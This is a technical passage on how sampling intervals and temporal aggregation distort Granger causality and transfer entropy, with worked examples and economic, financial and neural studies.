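Results from real data are less tidy. Mamingi recounts a 1999 study by Marcellino of two Canadian interest rates. In monthly data, past changes in the 90-day deposit rate helped to predict the 10-year bond yield. In quarterly data they did not, whether Marcellino used quarter-end values or averages. In half-yearly data the bond yield responded to the gap between the two rates, so the deposit rate again helped to predict it. The long-run relation between the rates was the same at every interval. Aggregation can even reverse the apparent direction of causality. Giles (2014) found that crude oil prices lead gasoline prices in daily data, as expected, but aggregated data suggested the opposite.

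Prices are often non-stationary, which limits the protection that skip sampling offers. Analysts usually convert a non-stationary series into changes before testing for GC. The change between two quarter-end prices is the sum of the three monthly changes, so skip sampling a price and then taking changes is the same as aggregating the changes. If x and y in the delayed-copy example are monthly price changes, the changes in quarter-end prices produce the spurious GC of 0.067 in the table, even though no prices were averaged.

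Rajaguru and colleagues proved that, for first-order pairs with uncorrelated noise, skip sampling preserves a one-way link if the source is stationary. If the source is non-stationary, skip sampling can create false feedback, unless the source's changes are independent of one another. They then simulated 100,000 random systems with 1,200 observations each, keeping every third or every twelfth value. The table gives the percentage of tests in which a link was significant at the 5 per cent level.

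| System | False link, m = 3 | False link, m = 12 | Real link, m = 3 | Real link, m = 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-order, both series stationary | 5 | 5 | 79 | 18 |
| First-order, only the source non-stationary | 33 | 19 | 72 | 9 |
| First-order, both series non-stationary | 37 | 14 | 93 | 34 |
| Second-order, both series stationary (first lag) | 37 | 14 | 88 | 34 |

The last row matters most for anyone who relies on the older advice, because more than a third of the tests find a false link at m = 3 even though both series are stationary and the noise is uncorrelated. This agrees with the earlier counterexample to Solo's theorem, and an analyst can rarely assume that the target is first-order.

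The paper also reports no excess of false links in simulated first-order systems of three stationary series, which is harder to accept. By the Aᵐ rule, if the second series influences the third and the third influences the first, skipping the intermediate step should generally produce a direct coefficient from the second to the first.

The same paper examines US financial data for each trading day from 2010 to 2014. On 781 days, the 15-second data showed a one-way link from the S&P 500 share index to the VIX, a measure of expected share-price volatility. At one-minute intervals, the link was unchanged on 590 of those days and vanished on 96. On the remaining 95, the VIX appeared to lead the S&P 500, in a two-way link on 81 days and a one-way link on 14. The paper counts only those 14 as spurious. At ten-minute intervals, 652 of the 781 days showed no link.

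These data give little support to the distinction between stationary and non-stationary sources. The paper classifies the S&P 500 and the VIX as stationary, and 12 per cent of their one-way days gained a reverse link. It classifies S&P 500 futures and an index of VIX futures as non-stationary, and their figure was 15 per cent (14 of 94 days) when the interval rose from one minute to five. The classification is also doubtful, because S&P 500 futures track the S&P 500 itself.

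### Money and output

The best-known empirical case concerns whether money supply growth helps predict output growth. Monthly US data had suggested that it does not, which was evidence against theories in which monetary shocks drive the business cycle. Christiano and Eichenbaum examined whether the same result held in quarterly data.

They used M1 and the Federal Reserve's index of industrial production from 1952 to 1985, and regressed output growth on twelve lags of both series. They then averaged the monthly levels into quarters and repeated the test with twelve quarterly lags. A third test used real gross national product (GNP), which was available only quarterly. The table gives p-values for the hypothesis that money does not help predict output.

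| Period | Industrial production, monthly | Industrial production, quarterly | Real GNP, quarterly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1952–79 | 0.220 | 0.018 | 0.067 |
| 1961–79 | 0.093 | 0.023 | 0.060 |
| 1952–83 | 0.327 | 0.045 | 0.004 |
| 1961–83 | 0.123 | 0.039 | 0.024 |
| 1952–85 | 0.406 | 0.114 | 0.012 |
| 1961–85 | 0.215 | 0.107 | 0.041 |

Averaging lowered the p-value for industrial production in every period, by a factor of 2 to 12. In the four periods that end before 1985, this made the result significant at the 5 per cent level. The p-values fell even though the quarterly series has only a third as many observations, which would normally make a real link harder to detect. Christiano and Eichenbaum conclude that money was acting as a proxy for the missing monthly values of output.

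But the quarterly regression could also use older information about money, because its twelve lags cover three years, while twelve monthly lags cover only one. Stock's results suggest that this longer span matters. For 1954–84, the p-value was 0.784 in monthly data, 0.187 with six quarterly lags, and 0.062 with twelve.

Stock also split the data into six overlapping ten-year periods. Averaging lowered the p-value in three and raised it in the other three. In monthly data, money helped predict output in the 1950s and 1970s but not in the 1960s. Stock argues that the relation changed over time, and that pooling the whole post-war period hid a link that existed in some decades. But the ten-year quarterly tests are weak evidence either way, because a regression with twelve lags of each series estimates 25 coefficients from about 40 observations.

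### Modelling the average explicitly

An alternative is to build the averaging into the model. *Continuous Time Modelling Based on an Exact Discrete Time Representation* (Chambers, McCrorie and Thornton, 2018) surveys a method that starts with a continuous-time process and derives exactly what the recorded data should look like.

1. Write the system as differential equations with random shocks. If the source has no direct or indirect influence on the target, its coefficients in the target's equation are zero.
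2. Solve the equations over one recording interval, h. For a first-order system with coefficient matrix A, the next reading is the matrix exponential e^(Ah) times the present one, plus noise.
3. For a flow, integrate the solution over the interval. This adds the moving-average term that averaging creates.
4. Fit the resulting model to the data, with all its coefficients tied to the original parameters, and test whether the source's coefficients are zero in continuous time.

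Harvey and Stock applied this approach to monthly M1 and industrial production from 1960 to 1985. Ordinary monthly VARs gave p-values below 0.005 for the hypothesis that money does not help to predict output, whatever the number of lags. The continuous-time model gave 0.052 or 0.073, depending on how they removed the trend. Harvey and Stock still reject the hypothesis at the 10 per cent level, so Chambers and colleagues overstate the result when they cite it as evidence that money did not Granger-cause output.

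The treatment of trends also had a large effect. Christiano and Eichenbaum's monthly test for 1961–85, with twelve lags and no detrending, gave a p-value of 0.215. Harvey and Stock's twelve-lag test on detrended growth rates, for almost the same period, gave 0.0045. Aggregation is only one of several choices that could have changed the conclusion about money.

McCrorie and Chambers (2004), in *Granger Causality and the Sampling of Economic Processes*, tested for Granger causality between money and income using a model with the restrictions from aggregation imposed exactly, approximately and not at all. They report that accounting for aggregation had an important effect on the results, even when the restrictions were only approximate. They also describe a study of exchange rates by Renault, Sekkat and Szafarz, who attributed an apparent link between the German mark and the Swiss franc at some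 sampling intervals to a "discrete-time illusion".

The main problem is that different continuous-time systems can produce identical records. For example, if a cycle makes one extra full turn between readings, the readings don't change. Chambers and colleagues give a condition that excludes this ambiguity in first-order systems, but it also excludes cycles and some kinds of trend that economists expect to find. Researchers then have to add restrictions from economic theory or limit the parameters in advance, so their conclusions about causality depend partly on those assumptions.

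A continuous-time model can also give a more plausible answer without fitting the data well. Christiano and Eichenbaum estimated how long US manufacturers take to close 95 per cent of the gap between their actual and desired inventories. The continuous-time model, fitted to monthly data, gave 17 days. An ordinary discrete-time model gave estimates that grew with the recording interval: 46 days with monthly data, 211 with quarterly data and 1,980 with annual data. Seventeen days is much easier to believe than the annual estimate of over five years. But the data were inconsistent with restrictions in both kinds of model, and the continuous-time version fitted no better overall.

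### Keeping the faster series

Sometimes one series is available more often than the other, as with monthly money and quarterly GNP. Researchers usually average the faster series down to the slower rate. In *Testing for Granger Causality with Mixed Frequency Data*, Ghysels, Hill and Motegi instead develop tests that use each series at its own rate. They show that these tests recover the underlying causal relations better than tests at a common low frequency. The tests also have more power, both in finite samples and in large-sample theory for weak links.

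But greater power doesn't protect against spurious flow. In the delayed-copy example, suppose y is available only as pair sums, while x is available at every step. The latest value of x equals the first value in y's latest pair, so subtracting it from the sum gives the pair's second value exactly. The spurious GC from x to y is still 0.053, and a test now needs only one lag to find it. If y is the faster series instead, its own record already contains its latest value, and the spurious flow disappears. Mixed-frequency data are therefore safest when the target is the faster series. In a test of whether monthly money predicts quarterly GNP, the target is the slower series, so a significant result could still mean that money follows output.

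## Correlation within a single time step

When a source acts on its target faster than the recording interval, some of the influence usually appears in the recorded data as zero-lag correlation between the two series' prediction errors. GC and TE omit this correlation because they use only the source's past. In slowly recorded data, it can make up most of the dependence between the two series.

### Geweke's three terms

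In 1982 Geweke divided the total linear dependence between two series into two directed terms and one without a direction. Ding, Chen and Bressler, in *Granger Causality*, give the formulas for a single pair. Let Sx and Sy be the error variances when an analyst predicts each series from its own past, and Tx and Ty the variances when the analyst uses both pasts. Let D = TxTy − c², where c is the covariance between the last two errors. Then

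GC from y to x = ln(Sx/Tx)

GC from x to y = ln(Sy/Ty)

instantaneous term = ln(TxTy/D)

total = ln(SxSy/D).

The first three terms add up to the total because Tx and Ty cancel. The instantaneous term equals −ln(1 − r²), where r is the correlation between the two errors, so swapping x and y leaves it unchanged. Absence of flow is "strong" in Solo's sense only if this term is also zero.

For groups of series, Solo shows that the instantaneous term depends only on the canonical correlations, which are correlations between the best-matched weighted sums of the two groups' errors. Dufour and Taamouti (2009) extend Geweke's measures to any prediction horizon. Ding and colleagues warn that when the instantaneous term is broken down by frequency, it can be negative at some frequencies and may then have no clear physical meaning.

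In the copying system with source memory, skip sampling moves dependence from one term to another. The source is x(t) = 0.8x(t−1) + u(t) and the target is y(t) = x(t−1) + e(t), where u and e are independent noise terms, each with variance 1.

| m | GC, source to target | GC, target to source | Instantaneous term | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.863 | 0 | 0 | 0.863 |
| 2 | 0.375 | 0 | 0.217 | 0.592 |
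| 5 | 0.071 | 0 | 0.539 | 0.610 |
| 10 | 0.007 | 0 | 0.626 | 0.633 |

At m = 10, about 99 per cent of the remaining dependence has no direction. If the source had no memory, skip sampling would leave no dependence.

Averaging produces zero-lag correlation even when the source has no memory, because a shock and its effect can fall in the same block. The same applies to any record that groups events into coarse steps, such as the turns in an AI agent's log. In the copying system without memory, GC is 0.69 at the full rate, and the instantaneous term approaches that value as the blocks lengthen. With source memory of 0.8, the instantaneous term approaches 3.26, nearly four times that system's full-rate GC. Long averages remove much more of the target's independent noise than of the source's slow fluctuations, so the averaged series look more alike than the original ones.

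### Directed information

Some studies report directed information instead of TE. James Massey defined it in 1990 as the information that the source's past and present give about the target's present, beyond the target's own past. *Directed Information* (Tsur, Sabag and colleagues, 2026) shows that the directed information rate for stationary processes is TE plus an instantaneous term. For Gaussian processes, that term is half of Geweke's instantaneous term.

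In the table's system at m = 5, TE is 0.036 nats from source to target and zero from target to source. Directed information is 0.305 nats from source to target and 0.269 nats from target to source. The 0.269 nats come entirely from zero-lag correlation, so an analyst who treats them as information flow will report feedback in a one-way system.

Adding the two directed informations counts the instantaneous term twice. Massey's conservation law avoids this by delaying one series by a step, so that the two directions sum to the mutual information between the whole records. Which series is delayed determines which direction includes the instantaneous term. Tsur and colleagues also give a symmetric version that keeps the term separate, as Geweke does. They write that GC equals directed information, up to a constant, for linear autoregressive processes. By their own decomposition, this holds only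 if the instantaneous term is zero or the source enters with a delay.

### Correlation between the values themselves

Correlation also weakens GC in a way that doesn't depend on the prediction errors. *Correlation-induced suppression of Granger causality and Gaussian transfer entropy* compares two quantities for first-order systems. The response, R, is the squared coefficient from source to target, multiplied by the source's variance and divided by the target's noise variance. The other quantity, G, is the proportional increase in the target's error variance when a one-lag regression omits the source, so that GC = ln(1 + G). The paper proves that

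G = R(1 − ρ²),

where ρ is the correlation between the current values of source and target. If the two values are similar, the target's own latest value can partly replace the source's, and the regression credits the source only with the rest.

In the copying system at full rate, R is 2.78 and ρ² is 0.47, which makes G 1.47 and the one-lag GC 0.90. This suppression occurs without any zero-lag correlation in the sense used here, because the prediction errors are uncorrelated. Under skip sampling, GC falls from 0.863 to 0.007 in the table because the lagged effect weakens and more noise accumulates between readings. Suppression can't explain this fall, since skip sampling leaves ρ unchanged. Averaging, however, raises ρ in this system, which increases the suppression.

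The paper applied the formula to resting-state brain scans of 10 people. The scans recorded 80 regions, grouped into eight networks, every 0.72 seconds. On average, G was 39.4 per cent below R when the calculation conditioned only on the target network, and 73.0 per cent below when it also conditioned on all the other regions. Both quantities come from the same fitted model, so the gap measures how strongly the regions fluctuate together. It does not show that GC missed 73 per cent of the real influence between networks.

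### What remains at very long intervals

Breitung and Swanson studied what happens to Granger causality and zero-lag correlation as the recording interval grows without limit. They assumed that the original prediction errors are uncorrelated and that no relevant variable is missing, so any zero-lag correlation in the slow record comes from how the data were recorded.

For stationary series, the covariance between one record and the next goes to zero under both skip sampling and averaging, and GC goes with it. The covariance within a step remains. For a first-order VAR it approaches

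Σ + AΣAᵀ + A²Σ(A²)ᵀ + … for skip sampling, and

(I − A)⁻¹Σ(I − Aᵀ)⁻¹ for block sums scaled by the square root of their length.

In the skip-sampling formula, a shock contributes to the covariance between two series only if it affects both at the same moment. The averaging formula sums the shock's effects on each series over all later steps, then multiplies the two sums. The timing of the effects therefore doesn't matter, so averaging preserves links that skip sampling deletes.

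For non-stationary series, changes in the block averages keep a moving-average term with coefficient 2 − √3, about 0.27, however long the blocks are. This term produces Working's correlation of one quarter. But the coefficient is the same for every series, so one series' past still adds nothing to the prediction of another.

The remaining covariance can contain information about the original links. Breitung and Swanson extract this information using partial correlation, the correlation between two series after removing what the other series explain. They prove that the partial correlation between two averaged series approaches zero if neither influences the other and at least one of them influences no third series. They illustrate the result with three systems.

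**Example A** is a chain in which x influences y and y influences z, each with a delay of one step. If both coefficients are 1, the long averages of x and z have a correlation of 0.58. Their partial correlation given y is zero, which correctly indicates that x and z have no direct link.

**Example B** has two sources and one target:

x(t) = ay(t−1) + bz(t−1) + ε₁(t), while y and z are independent noise.

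In the limit, y and z are uncorrelated, but they become correlated once x is known. If x is high and y is low, z was probably high. Their conditional covariance is −ab/(a² + b² + 1). The paper labels this a partial correlation, but with a = b = 1 the covariance is −1/3 and each conditional variance is 2/3, so the partial correlation is −1/2.

Example B has no feedback, so it contradicts a corollary in the same paper, which states that spurious links cannot arise if the original system has no feedback. More generally, long averages show a partial correlation between two series if one directly influences the other or if both directly influence a third, unless the effects cancel exactly.

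**Example C** applies skip sampling to the chain from Example A. According to the paper, the indirect link from x to z then appears as a direct one. This is true if x depends on its own past, but in the equations as printed it does not, and the three skip-sampled series are independent. With a coefficient of 0.8 on x's own last value and both link coefficients equal to 1, the partial correlation between x and z given y is about 0.21 at long sampling intervals, although x acts on z only through y.

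### How long is long enough?

The limit is useful only if real recording intervals come close to it. Breitung and Swanson simulated the chain from x to y to z. Each series had a coefficient a on its own previous value, and each link had a coefficient of 0.5. They averaged the data into 100 blocks, fitted a VAR with four lags, and tested whether the errors of x and z had zero partial correlation given the error of y. The table gives the percentage of runs in which a test at the 5 per cent level detected a link between x and z.

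| Steps per block | a = 0 | a = 0.4 | a = 0.6 | a = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 11 | 11 | 11 |
| 5 | 7 | 16 | 33 | 61 |
| 10 | 7 | 10 | 35 | 95 |
| 20 | 7 | 8 | 19 | 98 |
| 100 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 47 |
| 500 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 11 |

With a = 0.8, a shock's direct effect on its own series halves in about three steps. Blocks of 20 steps are much longer than that, yet the test still finds the false link in 98 per cent of runs, and in almost half of runs with blocks of 100 steps. The low rate at two steps is little reassurance, because x needs two steps to reach z, so little of its influence can appear within a block.

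The rates settle at 7 per cent rather than the 5 per cent limit stated in the paper, probably because the test does not account for the twelve lag coefficients already estimated in each equation.

### Giving the correlation a direction

The most cautious choice is to report the instantaneous term next to the two GCs without assigning it a direction, but in the copying system at m = 10 this leaves 99 per cent of the dependence unexplained. The term may also arise without any influence between the two series. Ding and colleagues suggest a common driving input as one possible cause.

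Economists often impose an ordering instead, assuming that one series can affect the other within the step but not the reverse. They can't test this assumption from the data if the errors are Gaussian. *Relating Granger causality to directed information theory for networks of stochastic processes* (2009) notes that a model with correlated errors can be converted into one with a same-step effect, and back. Hoover (2006), in *Causality in Economics and Econometrics*, shows for two variables that models with same-step effects in opposite directions fit the data equally well. Granger warned in 1969 that choosing such an ordering can give a model "a spurious causal-chain appearance".

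The choice of ordering can have a large effect. In the copying system at m = 5, the squared correlation between the errors is 0.42, so whichever variable is put first is credited with 42 per cent of the other's error variance. Christopher Sims, who introduced VARs to macroeconomics, at first treated the ordering as unimportant, but changed his position after critics showed that the results depended on it. Researchers now usually defend their ordering with economic theory, but Hoover considers that support typically weak.

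With three or more series, the pattern of correlations sometimes reveals a direction. Swanson and Granger proposed in 1997 to treat the VAR's errors as the original variables with their dynamics removed, and to search for a causal graph that fits them. In Example B, y and z are uncorrelated but become correlated after conditioning on x, which fits arrows from both into x. This partial correlation, which looked spurious, identifies the direction. In Example A, the same pattern could come from the chain, the reversed chain or a system in which y drives both neighbours, so the search leaves the links undirected.

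Standard search methods assume no loops and no missing common drivers. According to Hoover, one such method was effective in simulations at selecting the true links and moderately effective at identifying their direction when signals were strong. But the search starts from estimated partial correlations, which are wrong in up to 98 per cent of runs in the persistent chain above.

Hyvärinen and colleagues use non-Gaussian errors, which can reveal a direction even with two series. Suppose the source's error s is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the target's error is s + n, where n has the same distribution as s and is independent of it. Regressing the target's error on the source's leaves n. Regressing the source's error on the target's leaves (s − n)/2, which is uncorrelated with the target's error but not independent of it, because it is zero whenever the target's error is 2 or −2. Only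 the regression in the correct direction leaves a remainder independent of the predictor, whereas with Gaussian errors both regressions would.

Skip sampling can violate this method's assumption that one error directly affects the other. In the copying system, the slow errors are 0.8C + u for the source and C + e for the target, where C collects the shocks from the skipped steps. If these shocks are non-Gaussian, neither regression leaves an independent remainder, so an unrecorded process appears to drive both series. Averaging also pushes the errors towards a Gaussian distribution, because it sums many shocks. The evidence for a direction therefore weakens as more of the influence moves into zero-lag correlation.

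Faes and colleagues add same-step terms to TE in one of two ways. If the analyst believes that the same-step effect is causal, they include the source's present value along with its past. This gives the same quantity as directed information, and it attributes all the same-step correlation to whichever series the analyst calls the source. If the analyst believes that the effect isn't causal, they condition both entropies in TE on the source's present value, so that TE measures only what the source's past adds beyond that value.

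The second version can be positive even when nothing flows from y to x. Let x and e be independent white noise with unit variance, and let y(t) = 0.8y(t−1) + x(t) + e(t). The past of y contains no information about x(t), so ordinary TE from y to x is zero. But once y(t) is known, y(t−1) helps to work out how much of y(t) came from x(t), and the adjusted TE is 0.19 nats. The result is the same if x has no effect on y and the two share noise within the step, because the two models are statistically equivalent.

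Evidence from outside the data can settle the direction of causation when the correlations leave it open. Hoover describes Herbert Simon's approach, which uses an event known to have changed one variable, such as a new policy. If x causes y, a change in how y responds to x should not affect the behaviour of x. For series with a stable long-run relation (cointegration), *Temporal aggregation, cointegration and causality inference* (2008) proposes a sign rule, since aggregation doesn't alter that relation.

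### Whether a cause can act instantly

Granger thought that real causes always take time. In a 1988 passage that Breitung and Swanson adopt as their starting point, he wrote that "the true causal lag may be very small but never actually zero". On this view, apparent instantaneous causality always comes from slow recording or missing variables, the two sources he had named in 1969.

Some economists reject the link between causation and time order. Hoover reports that Simon defined causal direction by the structure of a system of equations, so that x causes y if one can determine x without knowing y but cannot determine y without knowing x. Arnold Zellner objected that temporal order is not the usual scientific or philosophical basis for causation. Many economic models determine prices and quantities simultaneously.

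Granger's view is plausible for physical influence, but an analyst with quarterly data can't use it to determine which way the influence ran. Even if the view is correct, GC can miss influence at that interval. In one of Hoover's models, x affects y only within the recorded step and neither variable depends directly on the past of x, so GC from x to y is zero. In another, a lagged effect exactly cancels a same-step one. Hoover compares this to a helmsman who turns the rudder to offset each wave, so the rudder's position doesn't predict the ship's course even though the rudder steers the ship.

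Faster recording can partly test whether slow recording causes the instantaneous term. Granger expected many cases of apparent instantaneous causality in economics to disappear if the variables were recorded more often. If slow recording is the cause, the instantaneous term should shrink and GC should grow as the interval shortens, as they do in the copying system between m = 10 and m = 1. If the instantaneous term stays large at intervals well below any plausible delay, a missing driver or shared measurement noise is the more likely explanation.

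## Choosing a sampling interval for continuous signals

For a continuous signal such as a voltage, faster sampling reduces the missed and false links that slow sampling causes, but only up to a point. As the interval between readings shrinks, GC from one reading to the next falls towards zero, and the regression needs more lags to cover the same stretch of the past. The best interval for detecting a link lies between the extremes, although some intermediate intervals are much worse than slightly shorter or longer ones.

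### Prediction over a finite time

A continuous-time process has no "next step", so the analyst has to decide how far ahead to predict. Barnett and Seth pick a horizon h and compare two predictions of the target at time t + h. One uses the target's complete past up to time t, and the other uses the complete past of both processes. If V₁ and V₂ are the error variances of these predictions, then

GC(h) = ln[V₁(h) / V₂(h)].

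This is the value that GC approaches if the analyst records more and more finely while keeping the horizon fixed in milliseconds.

GC(h) goes to zero as the sampling interval h becomes very short or very long. Over a very short interval, the target changes mostly because of new noise, whose variance is proportional to h. The source changes the target by an amount proportional to h, so it contributes variance proportional to h². The source's share of the error, and therefore GC, shrinks in proportion to h. Over a very long interval, GC goes to zero because the past no longer helps predict the target.

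Dividing by the horizon before taking the limit gives a quantity that doesn't vanish, the flow rate:

flow rate = limit of GC(h)/h as h → 0.

The GC rate has units of nats per millisecond (or per second), and for Gaussian processes the TE rate is half as large. An analyst can approximate the GC rate from recorded data by dividing the GC between successive readings by the sampling interval Δ, because this ratio converges to the GC rate as Δ approaches zero.

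*Noncausality in Continuous Time* (Fougere and Florens, 1996) distinguishes no flow over the next instant from no flow at any horizon. A result proved in *Noncausality in Continuous Time Models* (Comte and Renault, 1996) makes the two conditions equivalent for a pair of processes, so a flow rate of zero rules out flow at any horizon. The equivalence fails once the analyst conditions on a third process, because an influence can pass through that process and arrive later.

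### A link with a 30-millisecond delay

Barnett and Seth worked out one case exactly. In their model, y drives x after a delay of 30 milliseconds:

dx(t) = −a x(t) dt + c y(t − 30) dt + dW₁(t)

dy(t) = −b y(t) dt + dW₂(t).

Each variable drifts back towards zero and receives independent random shocks with a variance of 1 per millisecond. The decay time is 1/a = 5 ms for x and 1/b = 6 ms for y, and the coupling c is 1/8 per ms. Without the delay, the model would be an Ornstein–Uhlenbeck process, the standard linear model in continuous time. Barnett and Seth consider that process implausible for brain signals because it has no finite delays.

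The flow rate from y to x is

√(b² + c²) − b = 5/24 − 4/24 = 1/24 nat per ms.

Over the next instant, x depends on only one source value, y(t − 30), which has already occurred. The flow rate is c² times P, the part of that value's variance that x's own past leaves unexplained, and the delay does not affect it. P settles at the level where new noise in y balances the information x provides about y, which gives c²P² + 2bP = 1 and P = 8/3. The overall variance of y is 3, so x's past explains only a ninth of it, and the flow rate is (1/64) × (8/3) = 1/24. The TE rate is about 30 bits per second.

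The delay affects GC at longer horizons. GC(h) is 0.039 at a horizon of 1 ms and 0.148 at 5 ms, then levels off at about 0.228. It peaks just beyond 30 ms and falls to 0.062 at 40 ms and 0.005 at 50 ms. When the horizon is longer than the delay, part of y's contribution to x comes from values of y that have not yet occurred when the prediction is made.

The decay is eventually exponential, by a factor of e about every 3 ms. Barnett and Seth give the exponent as the smaller of a and b, which would mean a factor of e every 6 ms, but their error formulas involve squares, which imply twice that rate.

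A sampled record contains only the readings, so its GC is usually lower than the continuous signal's GC at the same horizon. The table gives both values, calculated from Barnett and Seth's formulas.

| Interval Δ (ms) | Continuous GC at horizon Δ | GC in the sampled record | Sampled GC per ms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.039 | 0.038 | 0.038 |
| 2 | 0.073 | 0.068 | 0.034 |
| 5 | 0.148 | 0.120 | 0.024 |
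| 10 | 0.205 | 0.134 | 0.013 |
| 16.5 | 0.224 | 0.169 | 0.010 |
| 24 | 0.227 | 0.023 | 0.001 |
| 33 | 0.203 | 0.169 | 0.005 |
| 40 | 0.062 | 0.060 | 0.002 |
| 60 | 0.0003 | 0.0003 | 0.000005 |

Sampling every 24 ms retains only a tenth of the continuous GC, while sampling less often, every 33 ms, retains most of it.

This happens because of when y is sampled. Suppose the latest reading was at time t. With an interval of 24 ms, the next value of x depends mainly on y during the few milliseconds before t − 6. The nearest readings of y are at t, too late, and at t − 24, much too early for a process with a memory of 6 ms. With an interval of 33 ms, the next value of x depends on y during the few milliseconds before t + 3, and the reading at t is in the middle of that period.

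The same thing happens on a smaller scale at shorter intervals. Sampled GC rises most steeply near 30, 15 and 10 ms, where the interval divides the delay exactly. It dips between these intervals, most deeply between half the delay and the full delay.

The depth of the dip depends on the memories of x and y. When Barnett and Seth shortened the memory of x, the bottom of the dip came close to zero. When they made both memories about as long as the delay, the dip nearly disappeared, because neighbouring readings of y then carry much the same information. They expect a system with many different delays to blur these oscillations, but they did not test one.

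### How often a test misses the link

A larger GC is easier to detect only if the number of readings and the number of lags stay the same, and changing the interval changes both. Barnett and Seth considered a recording of fixed duration T, from which an analyst may keep every reading or only some. As the interval Δ grows, GC follows the irregular curve above, the number of readings falls as T/Δ, and the regression needs fewer lags to reach back 30 ms. In their simulations, the Akaike information criterion, a standard criterion for choosing the number of lags, selected about 30/Δ (with Δ in ms), with a minimum of one.

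For a known GC, the test statistic approximately follows a non-central chi-squared distribution, which gives the false-negative rate. The next table lists this rate for the sampled GC values above, using a test at the 5 per cent level.

| Interval (ms) | Lags | Links missed, 1,000 ms recording | Links missed, 8,000 ms recording |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 4% | under 0.1% |
| 2 | 15 | 2% | under 0.1% |
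| 5 | 6 | 3% | under 0.1% |
| 10 | 3 | 12% | under 0.1% |
| 16.5 | 2 | 17% | under 0.1% |
| 24 | 1 | 84% | 21% |
| 33 | 1 | 38% | under 0.1% |
| 40 | 1 | 77% | 7% |
| 60 | 1 | 95% | 95% |

With one second of data, the best sampling interval is 2 or 3 ms, far below the delay. With eight seconds, the choice hardly matters below about 20 ms, but the test still performs poorly around 24 ms and does no better than chance at 60 ms.

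At short sampling intervals, the strength of the evidence is roughly the number of readings times GC. As the interval shrinks, this product approaches the duration times the flow rate, which is about 42 for a one-second recording. The extra readings therefore make up for the smaller GC at each step. But they don't make up for the growing number of lags, because each additional coefficient lets the regression fit more noise. At 0.1 ms the regression needs 300 lags, and the test would miss the link about half the time. In Barnett and Seth's formula, this loss comes from the added lags, although they attribute it mainly to the shrinking GC and treat the lags as making it worse.

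Simulations tested the theory with 10,000 recordings of 8,000 ms at each sampling interval from 1 to 60 ms, with the number of lags chosen separately for each recording. The average GC and the false-negative rates agreed closely with the predictions, including the poor detection at intervals between half the delay and the full delay. In the other direction, from x to y, the true GC is zero at every interval, and the test's false-positive rate was near 5 per cent. That rate had a small peak just below 30 ms and rose at the longest intervals, where few readings remain and a regression with finitely many lags describes the record less well.

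The advice is different if storage or the cost of each measurement fixes the number of readings but the duration can vary. Barnett and Seth found numerically that the best interval is then slightly longer than the delay, however many readings there are. With 100 readings, the same formula gives a false-negative rate of 26 per cent at 5 ms and 2 per cent at 33 ms. The readings cover half a second at the shorter interval and more than three seconds at the longer one. The duration is nearly always fixed for an experimenter who has already made the recording, but one who is still planning it may instead be limited by the number of readings.

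Researchers often downsample electrical brain recordings from more than 1,000 Hz to between 100 and 500 Hz, or one sample every 2 to 10 ms. Barnett and Seth mention this practice only anecdotally. These intervals suit their model well but would be much less suitable for a system with a 5 ms delay.

Their analysis leaves out measurement noise, and noise is another reason not to sample as finely as possible. In financial data, prices at very short intervals reflect the mechanics of trading as well as changes in value. *How Often to Sample a Continuous-Time Process* (Aït-Sahalia and Mykland) shows that with such noise, the best sampling frequency for estimating a model's parameters can be finite. Including the noise in the model restores the advantage of sampling more often. Noise does more harm to GC than to parameter estimation because it can also create false flow. *On the Sensitivity of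 Granger Causality to Errors‐In‐Variables, Linear Transformations and Subsampling* (Anderson, Deistler and Dufour, 2019) gives general conditions under which added noise or filtering distorts GC.

### Signals that oscillate

Many real signals oscillate on their own, unlike those in Barnett and Seth's model, and this produces a second set of bad sampling intervals that does not depend on the delay.

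Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2014), in *Analysis of sampling artifacts on the Granger causality analysis*, simulated two neurons with a single connection, from neuron y to neuron x. They used an integrate-and-fire model, in which each neuron's voltage builds up with its input and resets after crossing a threshold. In *Granger Causality Network Reconstruction of Conductance-Based Integrate-and-Fire Neuronal Systems* (Zhou, Xiao and colleagues, 2014), the same group had already recovered the connections in simulated networks of up to 100 such neurons with high accuracy, even though Granger causality is based on linear regression and the model's equations are non-linear, with a voltage jump at each reset.

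GC also worked for the two neurons when the interval was short. With a reading every 0.5 ms for 1,000 seconds, GC was 0.00083 from y to x and 0.00001 from x to y. The second value is what GC should be when there is no link, because estimated GC is too high by p/n on average, where p is the number of lags and n is the number of readings. Here, 20 lags divided by 2 million readings is 0.00001.

Zhou and colleagues then varied the sampling interval in a simulation with stronger input. GC from y to x rose and fell regularly, almost vanishing each time the interval increased by about 2 ms, and faded at long intervals. At some intervals they also found GC from x to y, where no connection exists. Both results appeared whether they analysed the voltages or only the spike times.

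The voltages in this simulation oscillated at about 250 cycles per second, or one cycle every 4 ms, so GC went through two cycles for each cycle of the signal. A simplified linear model explains the doubling. Let the source be a series of independent draws, and let its effect on the target after k steps have the weight e^(−dk)cos(βk + φ), a fading oscillation. Let the target have a large variance C and no memory. If the analyst keeps every k-th value, the most recent source value in the record is k steps old and supplies most of the prediction, so for large k

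GC ≈ e^(−2dk)cos²(βk + φ)/C.

The weight passes through zero twice in every cycle, and GC is close to zero each time. Solo's oscillating systems showed a similar effect, losing nearly all flow after a half-turn.

The doubling does not always occur. When Zhou and colleagues gave the target a rhythm but let the source's effect fade smoothly, GC oscillated at the target's own frequency. When the target and the coupling had different rhythms, GC oscillated at a frequency that matched neither, or had no clear frequency. An analyst who sees a strong peak in a signal's spectrum should therefore expect some bad sampling intervals, but can't reliably locate them from the peak alone.

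Their remedy is to go to intervals short enough for GC to be proportional to Δ, and to estimate the flow rate there:

1. Calculate GC at a range of short intervals and subtract p/n from each value.
2. Divide by the interval, and plot the result against the interval.
3. Look for the range in which the curve is flat. Its level is an estimate of the flow rate.

To find that range in advance, they use the coherence C(f), the squared correlation between the two signals at frequency f. Geweke's total dependence per unit of time approaches

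−∫ ln[1 − C(f)] df

as the interval shrinks, with the integral taken over all positive and negative frequencies. If the coherence is negligible above some frequency f₀, an interval below 1/(2f₀) should be short enough. For the two neurons, f₀ was about 500 cycles per second, which gives a limit of 1 ms, and Zhou and colleagues recommend 0.5 ms or less. In the flat range, the rate was clearly above zero from y to x and close to zero from x to y.

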